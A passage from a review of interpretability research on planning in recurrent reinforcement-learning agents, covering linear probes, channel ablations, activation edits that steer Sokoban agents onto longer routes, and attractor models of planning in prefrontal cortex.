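The appendices also report that decoders for the past and the future relied on overlapping units at short offsets and on more separate units at long ones, especially in networks with 90% of their weights pruned. This separation could reflect a division between memory and planning, or it could result from persistent movement. For example, if a unit's activity rises with both eastward position and eastward movement, the two signals reinforce each other in predicting a future position and oppose each other in predicting a past one. The unit can therefore look specialised for the future, especially at long offsets, where movement matters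 more.

A researcher could use RSA to test for information about the destination by comparing moments when the agent was in the same place, moving the same way and seeing nearly the same things, but later went to different patches. If hidden states grouped by destination before the paths separated, persistence could not explain the grouping. Holding the observation constant at those moments would show whether each destination had its own stable point. Neither result would show that the agent had compared the destinations.

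An intervention on the hidden state could distinguish a memory of position from a plan. If an agent navigates by its decoded present position, shifting that position ten cells east should make the agent stop about ten cells west of a remembered patch. Shifting the decoded future position alone should redirect the agent only if it uses that signal in choosing its route. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not edit the hidden state, but other researchers have made comparable edits in agents that play Sokoban.

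### Reading a plan from the board

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is visible, unlike the corridor of the T-Maze, so the recurrent state can hold intermediate results while the network computes what to do, without having to preserve information that has gone out of sight.

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which has three layers of LSTM memory arranged like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The layers update three times before every move. The network learned over 250 million time steps by model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game to search.

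For each square, the linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". A logistic regression on the 32 numbers in the agent's memory at one square predicted these labels far better than the same regression on the raw board. Giving the regression a 3-by-3 patch of squares helped a lot with the raw board but hardly at all with the memory, which suggests that the memory at each square stores that square's part of the route.

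This baseline is more demanding than average displacement because it measures how well a probe can predict from the input. It is still limited, since a future push can depend on walls and boxes on the other side of the board, which a linear function of nine squares cannot take into account.

The stronger evidence of planning is how the routes change. Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave the network 15 extra updates while the board stayed the same. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved over those updates. Because the input was constant, the improvement had to come from the recurrent dynamics.

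They also show episodes in which the decoded plan first sends a box through a corridor where the agent can't get behind it, then changes to a longer route that works. In other episodes, two boxes are initially assigned to the same target and one is then reassigned. These are selected examples, but they provide evidence about evaluation, the second condition in the definition, that decoding accuracy can't provide.

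A decoded plan need not be an attractor. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, but on some of these boards the plan vanished after many steps, so under those inputs it was presumably a transient state rather than a stable fixed point.

### Steering the agent along a longer route

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent walked the route and 200 in which it pushed a box along it. As a control, they added random directions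 of similar size at the same squares.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across the five random sets. A large disturbance in any direction, applied on the short route, might sometimes turn the agent away from that route. The 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore modest evidence that the probe's directions matter there, while the 80.6% in the third layer is strong evidence.

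In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, after they edited a few squares, the network filled in the rest of the long route in the decoded plan, including squares they had not edited. An edit that only forced the next move would not have this effect.

Across checkpoints saved every million time steps during the first 50 million of training, the better the probes worked, the more additional puzzles the agent could solve after waiting five steps. This fits the idea that the decoded plans account for the benefit of extra time, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because many abilities improve together during training.

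### Individual channels and the weights between them

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in another DRC network trained by model-free reinforcement learning. They inspected its 96 channels, each with one value per square, and found that they could read many of them without a decoder. For instance, a high value in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. They classed 59 channels as carrying parts of the path and the other 37 as doing something else.

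They then removed the memory in selected channels by setting each channel's previous value to zero at every step and letting the network recompute it from the current observation. The channel could still take part in the current calculation but could not carry a plan forward. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 others. Doing it to a random set of 37 path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. The same procedure would be useful for GRU agents, because setting a unit to zero removes its current signal as well as its memory.

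In a separate test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations at 10,000 moments to make the agent take a different next action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing along the direction of a linear probe for box movement worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movement, channel edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe edits 20.7%. Editing channels that represent only the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels feed the output almost directly, so this result provides little evidence about planning.

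Bush and colleagues found the opposite, that edits to the agent's route worked better than edits to a box's route. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different situations. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues tested edits to the agent's route in levels with a stretch where the agent walks without a box, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues included moments when it was pushing one.

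The channels also contain information that a probe's labels can leave out. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the direction of the second push appears early in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. A probe trained to predict only the next push from that square would be scored on the first box alone.

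Labelling the channels makes the weights between them interpretable. Some weights carry activity in a "right" channel one square further right, which extends a path forwards from a box. Others extend paths backwards from the targets, and weaker weights allow a turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path and can spread back along it until an alternative replaces it. Bush and colleagues had already suggested, from decoded plans, that the agent searches in both directions, and the weights explain how it could do so.

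A simplified corridor shows why the strength of these weights matters. If each square passes 0.7 of its activity to the next, only 3% is left after ten squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.4 raises it to 0.98, which leaves 82%. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights of an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is a small test, but they predicted the change from the mechanism, and decoding alone would not have led them to it. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random starts.

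### One simulated sequence or all future steps at once

Some agents' planning can be detected without a decoder. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) uses meta-reinforcement learning to train an agent that can pause to simulate a sequence of actions sampled from its own policy. The recurrent network represents prefrontal cortex, and the simulated sequences represent hippocampal activity. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes this proposal as gradual policy improvement, in which prefrontal activity shifts to make rewarding sequences more likely. Because the simulation is a separate step, a researcher can withhold it or substitute a different sequence and measure the effect on the next action.

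The 2026 theory does without sequential simulation. Its handcrafted network, the spacetime attractor, has one neuron for every combination of a location $i$ and a number of future actions $\delta$. The neuron's activity $r_{\delta i}$ represents a plan to be at that location after that many actions. At a fixed point,

$$r_{\delta i} \propto e^{\beta R_{\delta i}} \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, r_{\delta-1,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_k A_{ki}\, r_{\delta+1,k}\Big),$$

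where $R_{\delta i}$ is the reward available there at that time, $\beta$ sets how strongly reward counts, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if one move leads from $j$ to $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first factor favours rewarding places. The other two require each place to be reachable from the planned place before it and to lead to the planned place after it. If no active location at step 1 leads to location $i$, the neuron for $i$ at step 2 stays silent, however large the reward.

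Jensen and colleagues then trained ordinary recurrent networks to see whether they would learn the same solution. The networks had 800 ungated units and were trained by supervised imitation of optimal actions rather than from reward, with penalties for large weights and high activity. Each trial took place on a 4-by-4 maze in which every location had a different random reward at each of six steps. The network received all the rewards as input during an initial planning phase, after which this input went to zero and the network had to act.

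Jensen and colleagues used logistic decoders to recover the future locations, with a stricter test than in ForageWorld. They fitted each decoder without any trials from one current location and tested it only on trials from that location, so it could not succeed by learning which places usually follow a given starting point. The networks also represented the future more strongly than the past, unlike a record based only on persistent movement.

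Networks trained to reach a fixed or moving goal learned their tasks but did not reliably represent future locations explicitly. This is another reason for caution about ForageWorld, where the agent might return to a remembered patch without representing the steps in between.

The decoders also helped to interpret the weights. If the rows of $C$ are the directions that predict each location at each future time, the effective recurrent weights between those predictions are

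$$W_{\text{eff}} = C\,W_{\text{rec}}\,C^\top.$$

The weights between successive steps correlated at 0.91 with the maze's map of allowed moves, compared with 0.72 for the maps of other mazes. The control correlation is high because small mazes share many connections, so the relevant evidence is the difference between the two figures. In networks trained on a new maze in every trial, the directions that represented the future changed somewhat from maze to maze. A decoder fitted in one maze could therefore do worse in another even if the network planned equally well in both.

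### One stable plan or several

The handcrafted and trained networks represented similar plans, but perturbations revealed a difference in their dynamics. Jensen and colleagues gave both networks a maze with two good routes, one with rewards of 1 and the other with rewards of 0.7. Each network settled on the better route. The researchers then stimulated the direction that represented a single location halfway along the worse route.

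Weak stimulation had little effect, but strong stimulation switched the decoded plan to the whole of the worse route, including steps that were not stimulated. As a control, the researchers applied stimulation of the same size in random directions. When the stimulation toward the worse route stopped, the handcrafted network stayed with that route, whereas the trained network returned to the better one. They conclude that the handcrafted network has several stable fixed points and the trained network has one. The trained network should therefore be less likely to get stuck on an inferior plan.

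The single fixed point belongs to a given set of inputs. With different rewards, the network settles on a different plan.

The conclusion probably doesn't extend to the acting phase, when the reward input is zero but the network must still represent different remaining plans for trials that have reached the same location. A single stable fixed point couldn't do this, so the network presumably uses several fixed points or slow points. Even for the planning phase, stimulating one location in one reward setting can't rule out other stable points. The natural next step would be to search for fixed and slow points from many hidden states, with the inputs of each phase held constant.

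### What an edit adds

Hennig and colleagues could decode beliefs even from random networks, so the effect of editing a hidden state is better evidence that an agent uses a plan than decoding is. The most convincing edits predictably change something beyond the next action, such as a whole route or an unedited part of the plan. If an edit changes only the next action, the edited direction may lie close to the output.

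A successful edit shows that a pattern of activity can produce a behaviour, but the agent may not normally use the pattern to produce it. Removing the pattern tests whether the normal behaviour depends on it. Taufeeque and colleagues did both, so their evidence for the path channels is stronger than either experiment alone would give.

Pushing the hidden state and then releasing it shows whether it returns to a fixed point, but we can't say that the agent uses this structure unless the push also changes behaviour. The routes that Li and colleagues injected did change behaviour. Jensen and colleagues tested the stability of a plan by measuring its representation, and did not report whether the stimulated network would have acted on the switched plan.

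The dynamics also affect how to interpret an edit that fails. In the trained network of Jensen and colleagues, a brief push towards another route would fade before the network began to act, and someone who recorded only the actions might conclude that the network did not use the edited plan. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits to the short route at every step, which would counteract this fading. Recording both the hidden state and the behaviour after each edit would show whether the agent had failed to use the new plan or had already returned to the old one.
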